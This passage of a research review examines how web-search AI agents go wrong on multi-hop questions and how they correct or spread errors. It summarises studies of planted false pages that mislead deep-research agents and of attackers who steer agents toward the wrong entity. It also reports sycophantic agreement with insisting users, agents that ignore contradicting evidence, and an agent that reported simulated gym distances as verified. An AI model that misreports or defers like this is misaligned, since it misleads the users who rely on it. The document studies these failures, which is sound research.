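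Fact-checking can't remove these documents because their claims are true, so the check has to compare each document with the question. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. This reduced adoption of the nearby answer from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. The instruction seems to have stopped the agent from adopting some nearby answers without often leading it to the right one.

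The Sylvain Bouchard biography is a simple case of this problem because the two people have different first names. In a multi-hop search, the mismatch can be much subtler, such as when the search finds evidence about a director's first film instead of their first film to win a prize.

### False and planted pages

False evidence lowers accuracy most when it is relevant to the question. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. With one exception, unrelated passages, true or false, changed it by at most 6 points.

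In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often false documents mislead deep-research systems, which are agents that carry out many searches and write a long report. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each system with three different models. Without false documents, no report adopted the false conclusion chosen for its task. With one false document among those retrieved, 54.7% of reports did. Adding more changed the rate little, to 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three.

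The models could recognise the documents as misleading when asked about them directly. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including all three that ran the agents, had each judged it misleading. During a long research task, the same models didn't reliably make that check. Reports also seemed more likely to adopt the false material when less time was left for further research. 40.5% adopted it when it arrived at the start, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the writing began.

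The agents sensibly adopted false conclusions less often from documents attributed to low-authority institutions (46.2%) than from those attributed to high-authority ones (61.0%). But a page's attribution may be false, so an agent has to confirm it elsewhere before treating it as evidence of reliability. *ConflictRAG* reports that its component for scoring source credibility did 7.1% better than hand-written rules.

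Looking for a second source would have helped in a separate experiment. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built collections of artificial websites about invented events, with several true articles supporting each answer. One false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agent hardly searched more (6.61 tool calls on average, up from 6.45), and its stated confidence stayed high. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Because no model could know the invented facts, the experiment tested only how well the agent checked one page against others. A correct memory might have offered some protection.

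Such experiments show how false pages affect an agent that retrieves them, but not how often agents do. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation in their 458 sets of search results, and suggest that search engines keep most of it out of the top ten. An agent that distrusted every page would therefore miss many corrections to avoid a rare danger. The danger is greater where someone gains from a wrong answer, as with product recommendations.

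The rule can account for this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody would plant the page naming Bouchard, whoever created the show. The probability that the page turns up becomes 0.84 if Bouchard created the show and 0.24 if not, so the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 3.5. Bouchard's probability then rises to only 28%, and Small remains the more likely answer at 56%. More pages that the same person could have planted wouldn't help. The agent needs a source outside that person's control, such as the show's own credits.

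Zhu and colleagues tested two defences along these lines on DeerFlow, an instruction to treat retrieved claims as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported them, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Depending on the model, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion with no defence, 37% to 57% with the instruction, and 20% to 58% with the checking agent. With both defences, the lowest rate fell to 15%, but the rate for Intern-S1-Pro was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

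## Whether agents correct their own earlier wrong answer

A model often retrieves new evidence after it has already stated an answer, which is then part of its input. That answer came from the model's memory, so restating it adds no evidence and shouldn't change the odds between the recalled answer and the retrieved one, but in practice it can change them a lot. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) measures this effect with the evidence held fixed, then looks for the other points where a search can fail to correct the error.

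### Replaying a wrong answer

Pagadala and colleagues had four open-weight models (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b) answer the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus from memory. For each model, they kept the questions it got wrong, put its wrong answer back into the conversation, and asked again. For example, Nemotron had answered David James to a question whose gold answer is Sol Campbell. The wrong answers were the models' own, whereas in many single-passage experiments the researchers invented them.

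Three versions of the conversation included the earlier wrong answer, and a fourth left it out. In the hedged version, the model's own earlier turn gives David James as an uncertain best guess. In the confident version, that turn reads "The answer is David James." In the third, the user is certain that the answer is David James and asks the model to confirm it.

The models couldn't search in this experiment. They received one of four levels of evidence:

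- **None.**
- **Neutral.** Passages on the topic that contain neither the gold answer nor the model's wrong one.
- **Partial.** Passages from the benchmark's supporting documents that don't contain the gold answer.
- **Complete.** Up to 3,000 words from the supporting documents, including a passage with the gold answer.

For each question and level of evidence, a model saw the same passages in the same order under every wording, so the passages can't explain a difference between wordings. The experiment covered 709 questions. More than one model got many of them wrong, which made 1,843 pairs of model and question. Combining these pairs with the levels of evidence and wordings gave 26,665 tests. Another language model graded the single response from each test.

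### What the earlier answer cost

The table gives the results with complete evidence.

| Model | Accuracy, no earlier answer | Accuracy, confident earlier answer | Accuracy, insisting user | Repeated the error, confident | Repeated the error, insisting user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemma | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
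| Nemotron | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 27.5% | 49.1% |

Three of the models corrected themselves almost as well as if they had never given the wrong answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points with the confident wording and by 32.9 points when the user insisted. With the confident wording, it lost 102 right answers and gained 18. Qwen3.5 lost 10 and gained 10, which gives a rough idea of how much single responses vary by chance.

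Nemotron lost 102 right answers, and 82 of these were missed corrections, in which it returned to the old error. Under an insisting user, gpt-oss dropped 12.6 points and lost 67 right answers, but it abstained in 34 of those cases and agreed with the user in only 19. The grading counted a refusal to confirm the user's claim as an abstention, so some of the abstentions may have been a sensible reaction to the request. They still failed to give the user an answer that was in the passages.

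Each model faced questions it had previously answered wrongly, so the four sets of questions differ. This doesn't explain Nemotron's result, because on the 122 questions that all four models had answered wrongly, Nemotron repeated its confident error 25 times, while the others each did so one to four times. Differences in reasoning may partly explain the gap. In a smaller companion study, Nemotron's responses averaged 8 tokens and Qwen3.5's averaged 676. If Nemotron was as brief in the main experiment, it had little room to compare its earlier answer with the passages.

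The insisting-user condition changes the speaker, the wording and the request together, so it can't show which change makes models repeat the error. A separate test with search tools put the same hedged sentence in either the user's turn or the model's own. On average, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron repeated the error equally often in both cases (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −6 to 6). Insistence may therefore matter more than who is speaking, though Qwen3.5 repeated the error 7 points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points more often when it came from the model itself.

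An earlier wrong answer did far more harm when the passages didn't contain the correct answer. After a confident wrong answer, the share of definite answers that repeated the error was 81.8% with neutral passages, 53.2% with partial ones and 9.2% with complete ones. Even Gemma, which hardly ever repeated an error when it had complete evidence, did so often with neutral passages. It had abstained on 383 questions when it saw those passages and no earlier answer, but it repeated the confident wrong answer on 160 of them once that answer was in the conversation. A search agent will often be in this position, because many searches never find the deciding passage.

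### Other evidence that models defend what they said

Earlier work supports the idea that models give extra weight to answers they have already stated. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy and asked for a final answer. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible.

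The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. This fits poorly with the search test, where the results were equal for user and model, although a model may treat a user differently from a second model. Hiding the earlier answer doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far after opposing advice as Bayes' theorem prescribes, so it would have accepted too much bad advice.

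Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, traced a related effect inside 22 open models. A model's yes-or-no answer to "Is chess a sport?" shifted its answer to a different question about chess. Cancelling a single pattern in the network's internal state removed at least 83% of this influence in every model. The study used short questions without retrieved evidence, so the method still needs testing on search agents.

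A model can also repeat a wrong answer after that answer is removed from its context, and removing it helps only if the new evidence contains a better one. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) retested Qwen2.5-7B on 81 trivia questions it had answered wrongly twice in a row. Asking again several times corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat, which removes the earlier answer, corrected none. In a further test, one retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of such errors if it contained the right answer, and at most 12% if it didn't. This agrees with the supplied-evidence experiment, in which accuracy after a confident earlier answer was 83.4 points higher with complete passages than with neutral ones.

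That distinction may explain why instructions to reconsider work in some cases and not in others. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models often fix an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" cut the rate of such misses by 89.3% across fourteen open models. The models already had the information needed to catch those errors. Pagadala and colleagues told Nemotron to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence. In 72 responses, repeated errors fell only from 12 to 10 and right answers from 31 to 29, while abstentions rose from 2 to 13. Half of those responses came with neutral passages, which contained no right answer.

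A model that resists a user's false claims can also be harder to correct, as Claude Opus 5 was compared with Claude Sonnet 5. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopt a suggested answer that contradicts their own, when half of the suggestions were right. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 78%. When a source described as reliable made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time.

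Gemma and Qwen3.5 avoided this trade-off in the experiment with supplied passages. They almost never gave in to the insisting user and still answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. The passages let a model check the claim, whereas Shapira and colleagues gave it only an assertion and a description of the source. A model that rejects a source's unsupported assertion may still respond well to the source's text.

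### Four stages of a search

In a real search, the agent also has to find the passage and finish with an answer. The table lists the four stages at which an earlier error can survive and changes that could help at each.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The right page never appears in the results. | Better queries, indexing or ranking |
| Delivery | The page appears, but its deciding passage never reaches the model's input. | Longer previews, or a system that opens promising pages automatically |
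| Correction | The model has the passage but repeats its error, abstains or gives another wrong answer. | A model that revises its answers more readily, or an input without the earlier answer |
| Completion | The agent has the passage but never gives a usable answer. | A rule for when to stop searching |

To separate these stages, Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents. Each search returned the titles and 500-character previews of five pages, and the agent could open any of them. After at most 20 rounds, the system removed the search tools and prompted the agent for a final answer.

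On 100 questions, a hedged wrong answer in the conversation raised the share of runs that ended with that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In all 21 of Nemotron's cases, no page with the right answer appeared in the search results. Such a page appeared in eight of Qwen3.5's ten cases, but the agent opened it in only three. Better retrieval might have corrected Nemotron's runs, but it would not have been enough for most of Qwen3.5's.

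Retrieving more pages made little difference to the answers. When each search returned 20 results and the wrong answer was still in the conversation, the share of pages containing the right answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. However, they did not open such pages more often, and accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0), so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

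The next experiments tested interventions on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, with one run per condition. First, the researchers put a right page at the top of the agent's first search results. The agents still opened a page with a deciding passage in only 36% to 46% of runs, compared with 8% to 32% when they searched unaided. Accuracy rose by 22.0 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10.0 points for Nemotron, though the sample is so small that Nemotron's rise could be chance.

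The short previews probably made it harder for evidence to reach the agent. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on the same benchmark with previews of up to 512 tokens, roughly four times as long. A typical run opened only one to three pages, yet the best agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly. An agent can often read the evidence in these longer previews without opening the page.

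Researchers can also bypass retrieval and delivery by putting the deciding passage in the agent's instructions at the start of the run. Compared with a neutral passage in the same place, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. These gains are averaged over runs with and without the earlier wrong answer, so they mainly measure how much the passage helps. The earlier wrong answer lowered accuracy slightly. Qwen3.5 answered 23 of 25 questions correctly without it and 21 with it, and Nemotron answered 12 of 26 correctly without it and 9 with it.

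### Runs that end without an answer

Nemotron scored low after direct delivery mostly because it often failed to produce a final answer. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the deciding passage from the beginning but searched until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned no text. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. With the same passages and no search tools, it answered 89% of the same questions correctly.

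To fix these runs, the agent would have to stop searching earlier. Better retrieval or a greater willingness to revise would not help, and the experiment already tried the simplest remedy, which is to ask for a final answer at the limit. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) describes a rule that ends a search once the evidence covers the claims the answer needs. The rule cut redundant searches with little loss of accuracy in models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but it has not yet been tested on a failure like Nemotron's.

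The failure may also be less common under other settings. For these interventions, the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and allowed shorter outputs than in the 100-question runs. These differences also make the repeated-error rates hard to compare. Nemotron repeated its earlier error in 21 of the 100 runs, but in none of the 25 unaided runs of the later experiment, where 68% ended without a readable answer. An agent that gives no answer can't repeat its mistake, so the rate of repeated errors can be low because many runs fail to produce an answer.

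Formatting can also distort the scores. The scoring program rejected answer lines in bold type, and accepting them would raise Nemotron's right answers after delivery from 21 to 25. A side test with a small model, Qwen3-4B, produced a much larger false effect. The model scored 154 out of 400 without an earlier wrong answer and zero with one. Every response marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. Once the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 responses were correct.

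The four stages matter for stronger agents too. In the comparison by Liu, Mao and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and Deepseek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, at 69.2% and 68.6%, but Kimi left 16.5% of its runs unanswered and Deepseek only 0.7%. When Kimi answered wrongly, it had already retrieved a document with the right answer about three-quarters of the time, so more searching would do little to fix those errors.

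Tongyi DeepResearch left 38.0% of its runs unanswered, mostly because its input filled up. Search previews made up 85% of that input, and many of the unfinished runs had already retrieved a correct document. The questions in those runs were harder than average, so finishing the runs would not have made every answer correct. Longer previews help deliver evidence to the model, but they would fill the input sooner unless the system also removed old results.

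Removing the model's earlier answer involves a similar tradeoff. It would have prevented Nemotron's 16.1-point loss in the experiment with supplied passages. But in the 100-question search runs, starting with a correct earlier answer raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron. A system can't identify the wrong answers in advance, so deleting every earlier answer would also lose these gains.

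## How an early error carries through later steps

The replay experiments left a wrong answer in the conversation and tested whether the model repeated it. In a multi-hop search, an early error can determine the final answer without appearing in it. For example, in the invented *Saddle Rash* trajectory, the model mistakes Brendon Small for the creator and answers with Small's birth date.

### A wrong name becomes the next query

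The mistake enters the search when the model writes the query "Brendon Small birth date". The search engine receives only this query, not the user's question, so a good engine returns accurate pages about Small.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) measured how much the documents an agent reads at one step affect its next query. They ran a small agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. One passage names Linda Lingle as that governor but doesn't mention her party. Without that passage, the agent never learns whose party to look up.

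About 36% of the documents didn't help a model answer the question directly, but removing them made the run worse on a combined measure of the answer, the next query and the number of steps. Some of this 36% is probably noise, because the count includes any document whose removal did net harm, however small, and a replayed run can differ slightly for unrelated reasons.

Names explain part of the effect. A name that helped tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a name found only in irrelevant documents. The study covers only names the agent read, but a recalled name directs the next search in the same way.

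The results of a misdirected search look like success because they answer the query exactly and agree with each other. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026), which studies attackers who steer an agent towards the wrong entity, warns that later hops seldom correct such a mistake and often build a consistent chain in which every cited fact is true of someone, though not necessarily the right person. Small's biography is not evidence about who created *Saddle Rash*, because the same query would return it whoever created the show. An agent that treats a successful search as support for the assumption behind it will become more confident in that assumption without new evidence for it.

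Questions with several clues offer some protection against an early error, because a wrong candidate should fail at least one clue. But *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which presents a set of web-search questions about Korea, describes agents that commit to a plausible candidate before checking every clue. One agent settled on the wrong television drama and answered with "Trapped Heart", a song from that drama's soundtrack. The *Saddle Rash* question has no other clue that could rule out Small.

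An explicit check can also approve the wrong results. The agent in *ReSeek* marked its search for Loren Bouchard's birth date as sufficient, although the passages printed in the paper gave only a skater's birth date. With the same approval, the agent could have given the skater's date as its answer.

### A guess becomes a settled fact

An error can also spread through the agent's own text. The agent records "Brendon Small created *Saddle Rash*" from memory as a sub-answer. A few steps later, the claim appears beside facts from retrieved passages, and nothing marks it as a guess.

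Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this behaviour in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* and named it *snowballing*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then supported this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly identified that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In new conversations, ChatGPT labelled 67% of its own false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 labelled 87% of its own as false. Most of these later errors therefore came from justifying an answer the model had already given, rather than from missing knowledge.

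The questions were hard to solve in a single step, yet both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before any reasoning, which made an early error likely. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, accuracy rose sharply and the models no longer had trouble with the senator questions. But GPT-4 still made snowballed claims in about 95% of the cases it got wrong, because an error in the reasoning could now lead to further errors.

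*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long, repetitive tasks, where a model is more likely to make new errors when its input contains its past ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the finding, saying that the effect does not depend on model size and does not occur when models reason at length before answering. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns reduced the effect, while asking models to check their own work did not fully remove it. Hiding older turns suits tasks that don't need them, but a multi-hop search needs them because the bridge entity may appear only in an early turn.

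Errors in a search can be harder to catch than snowballed ones. A model that rechecked each claim separately would reject many false factorisations, but it would accept Small's birth date, because only the first claim, about who created the show, is false.

### One confirmed fact and a guess at the rest

A correct early step might also lead to errors if it encourages the model to fill in the remaining steps from memory. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet on 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue. The model received retrieved passages along with none, one, two or all three of the correct intermediate facts.

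Lathkar first marked the questions that a stronger search system, based on a graph of linked facts, had answered better than the ordinary system. Lathkar then calculated the probability that the model's answer to a random marked question sounds more confident than its answer to a random unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to the marking. Higher values mean that the model's less reliable answers tend to sound more confident.

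| Correct facts supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

Lathkar concludes that one confirmed fact leads the model to invent the rest with more confidence. This effect appeared only when the model also had retrieved passages. With one fact and no passages, the result was 0.534, statistically indistinguishable from 0.5. If the conclusion is right, an agent on a three-hop question faces the greatest risk just after its first successful search.

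The evidence for it is weak, however. The markings stayed fixed, so an answer that the extra fact had corrected still counted as unreliable, and the measure is not a rate of fabrication. The confidence score was based on the answer's wording, including how many names it contained, so the added fact could affect the score by supplying a name. With 160 questions, each result also has a standard error of roughly 0.04, about the size of the rise.

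The pattern was also absent in several other tests. Adding one fact lowered the result from 0.682 to 0.676 on two-hop questions and from 0.672 to 0.649 on four-hop ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed no rise on three-hop questions. Lathkar counts the four-hop result as confirming a proposed law that predicts a weaker rise at four hops, although the result fell.

### A summary loses the correction

A long run can exceed the model's input limit. Many systems then replace the older part of the record with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Suppose the agent recalls Small as the creator and later finds the page that names Bouchard. If the summary lists "Creator: Brendon Small" and "Next: confirm the birth date", the correction is lost, and the agent continues without being able to see that Small was only a guess.

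Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured the damage that summaries do. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three runs, stopped one successful run of each partway through, and had 12 models summarise the record to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary. On 79 BrowseComp questions, average accuracy depended on when the summary came:

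| Point in the run | Average accuracy after the summary |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 52.9% |
| One half | 42.6% |
| Three quarters | 34.6% |

Even with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, the agent answered only 62.0% of these questions correctly across the three points. Missing information made agents repeat work until they ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as a conclusion, they tended to stop too early.

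The decline with later summaries is probably due in part to the step limit, because the agent got only the steps that the original run had left. In a 30-step run, that leaves about 22 steps after an early summary but only seven or eight after a late one, so the agent has less chance to find lost evidence again. Each summary point also had a different set of questions, although Chen and colleagues balanced the sets by length. On coding tasks, accuracy instead rose from 64.0% to 86.1% as the summary came later, partly because finished work remained in the files.

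Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked where the content of 667 such summaries came from, using agents doing tasks in simulated apps. They found no source in the app's output or the previous summary for 3.4% of the entries for exact identifiers, such as names and values, compared with 67.7% of the to-do list items. Both figures are upper limits because the automatic check sometimes missed a source.

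These entries can cause failures. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles they had requested. The summary recorded this as sending "the" list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any earlier output, and 3 contradicted an earlier output.

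An entry without a source can still be right, since the summariser has to work out plans itself. Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-do items, yet 226 of the 270 runs succeeded, so most of these entries must have done no serious harm. The danger is greatest when a summary restates a guess as an established fact, because later summaries can then cite that summary as the source.

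### A model with errors and repairs

A simple calculation shows how much repairs matter. Suppose that each step introduces an error into a correct run with probability $e$, and repairs a run that already contains one with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the probability that the run is correct after $t$ steps, then:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t)$$

The first term covers correct runs that stay correct, and the second covers wrong runs that the agent repairs. A run that starts out correct has $p_0 = 1$, which gives:

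$$p_t = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^t$$

With $e = 0.1$, the share of correct runs is:

| Steps | No repair ($r = 0$) | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 75% |

*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues from the no-repair case that extra hops mainly compound single-step errors rather than pose a new kind of search problem. Without repair, accuracy falls towards zero as the run gets longer. With any constant repair rate, it levels off at $r/(r+e)$, which is 75% in the last column.

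This limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Halving $e$ to 0.05 or doubling $r$ to 0.6 would raise it to 86%. An agent that questions its conclusions more often may increase both rates, because it will also abandon some correct conclusions. If $e$ rose to 0.15 and $r$ to 0.45, the limit would still be 75%.

The model is too optimistic because its repairs are immediate and complete. After replacing Small with Bouchard, the agent still has to redo the search for a birth date. If this takes one extra step with a 0.1 probability of error, the share of correct runs after five steps falls from 77% to 70%, and the long-run limit falls from 75% to 67.5%. Redoing a longer chain of dependent steps would lower these shares further, and an agent near its step limit might correct the name but have no steps left to search again.

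The limit also holds only if old errors stay as easy to repair as new ones. If the agent could repair an error only in the next step, 68% of runs would be correct after five steps and 48% after ten, and the share would keep falling. It is also doubtful that $e$ is constant, since past errors in the input can make new ones more likely.

Steps also differ in how they respond to errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into teams of agents answering HotpotQA questions and measured how much each agent's output changed. An agent may reject, revise or adopt an error it receives. In the simplest version of their model, each agent passes on a fixed fraction of the distortion it receives. If three agents in a row passed on 80%, 50% and 90%, then 36% of the original distortion would reach the end.

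Yu and colleagues combined such estimates to predict how strongly errors would affect whole teams. Their predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the outcome directly. They measured changes in content, which don't always make the final answer wrong.

### Errors that research agents pass on

The model needs measured rates of error and repair, which are hard to obtain from real runs. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, came closest to measuring how often one error leads to another. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions for agents that search repeatedly and write reports. They split each run into single claims and actions, then looked for four types of error:

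| Type | What goes wrong | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The agent makes a claim its sources don't support, or cites the wrong source. | 10% to 15% of claims unsupported, and 7% to 21% wrongly cited |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it. | Scores of 0.10 to 0.48, where 1 is worst |
| Intent | The agent strays from the question or ignores one of its conditions. | 0.4% to 4% of actions astray, and 4% to 28% of conditions ignored |
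| Propagation | The agent plans an action that builds on an earlier false claim. | 0.2% to 1.8% of actions |

Zhan and colleagues linked two unsupported claims when a language model judged that the earlier one implied the later one. They also linked unsupported claims to the actions that relied on them. They then traced these links back to the *source errors* that started each chain. Only three of the six systems showed enough of their intermediate work for this analysis. For Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of source errors fell in the first third of the run. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer early source errors, and over 40% of its errors fell in the last third. Replacing its model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 hardly changed that pattern on a subset of 20 questions.

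The 57% figure is weaker evidence that early errors are especially likely to spread than it seems, because a source error has to come before the error it leads to. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would fall in the first third with probability $1 - (2/3)^2$, or about 56%. The implication test also can't show that one error caused another. If an agent states the same false claim twice, the first statement implies the second, even if the agent recalled each one independently.

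Even a low rate of propagated actions can add up over a long run. Twenty runs that Zhan and colleagues checked by hand averaged about 155 actions each. At that length, rates of 0.2% to 1.8% would mean 0.3 to 2.7 propagated actions per run, and one is enough to ruin an answer. In the *Saddle Rash* example, the search for Small's birth date is the only propagated action, and the claim that follows it counts as well supported. The rate also covers only actions, so it leaves out later false claims that rest on earlier ones.

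The rates don't describe ordinary use either. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the questions from a pool of about 320 because two other agents made the most errors on them, with propagation counting towards the error score. The other 25 questions have no answer. Even on these questions, propagation was rare per action, and unsupported claims and unused evidence are much more common problems.

Agents also used fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run, even when the later results were more relevant. A page that corrects the creator's name may therefore have less effect if the agent retrieves it after already relying on the wrong name.

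### Contradicting evidence that nobody used

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced individual errors through 95 failed runs. Most of these runs came from teams of agents that answered questions requiring web searches, calculations or files. For each run, Claude read the whole record and identified the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure.

In the 88 runs from the main collection, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. The visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the run, and the longest gap was 126 steps. Misread or ignored observations took a median of 8.5 steps to cause a visible failure, compared with 5 for invented facts, which usually reached the answer within a few turns.

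These distances partly follow from the study's definitions, which place the visible failure at the final output or the end of the run. Any early error that matters will therefore be far from it. Some runs also ended for unrelated reasons. In 26 of the 58 long runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

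In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents did not use this evidence in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

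Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or replanning, but none of these responses fully removed the false belief or faulty plan. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. For example, an agent that finds no birth date for Small on one website might search another without checking whether Small is the right person.

This can't be used to estimate the repair rate $r$, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. A run in which the agents fully repaired their one error would probably have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. Claude made all the judgments, and no human checked how reliable they were, which also limits the result. As a rough comparison, human annotators had separately marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases.

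### Early errors need not be fatal

The comparison with the human labels also provides evidence that agents can fix errors. In 11 runs, Claude placed the start of the failure later than the human annotators had. In most of these runs, the humans had marked a real error that the agents later fixed, and a different error caused the failure.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters solve competition mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked where each solution first became invalid. Over 85% of these points fell in the first 30% of the reasoning. The model often continued with steps that made sense locally but depended on the mistake, so wrong solutions tended to be longer than correct ones.

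For each failed solution, the researchers returned to the last valid step and had the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new attempt reached the right answer. The model could therefore solve these problems, and its original failures came from the particular continuations it had produced.

Each new attempt began before the mistake, so the result shows that the model could avoid the error but not that it could recover after making it. Someone also had to know where the mistake was and which new answer was right. In search, a model that confidently recalls Small may produce the same name in every new attempt, and only a search for the show's creator would expose the mistake. However, a search agent can obtain new facts, unlike the mathematics model.

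Recovery seems to become harder once later steps depend on the error. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and tested eight models on them with and without planted flaws, such as a false premise or conflicting evidence. A flaw could go unnoticed for several turns until the agent needed the affected information. Once a failure spread beyond the turn where it appeared, it was substantially more likely to persist than to disappear. Models that did better on the unaltered tasks sometimes lost more accuracy when the flaws were present.

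This fits the version of the model in which old errors are harder to repair than new ones. Checking who created *Saddle Rash* takes the least work before the first search for a birth date, when the agent has only one claim to replace.

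## Measuring error correction on multi-hop questions

A test of error correction must record the model's answer before it searches, the evidence it receives, and the outcome of the run. A correct final answer alone doesn't show that the model corrected an error, because the model may have known the answer all along, guessed it, or reached it with an error still in place.

### Right answers without a correction

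Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, tested how well two models could answer questions from memory. They started with 4,125 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA, and dropped 256 that their agent had answered without searching. On the remaining 3,869, without retrieval, a DeepSeek model still scored 36.65% exact match and Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%. Dropping questions that an agent answers without searching evidently leaves many that a model can answer from memory.

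Cai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's score to *contamination*, an overlap between a model's training data and the benchmark. But the model could have learned most of these facts from Wikipedia without seeing the test questions. The distinction hardly matters for a test of correction, because in either case the model had no error to correct.

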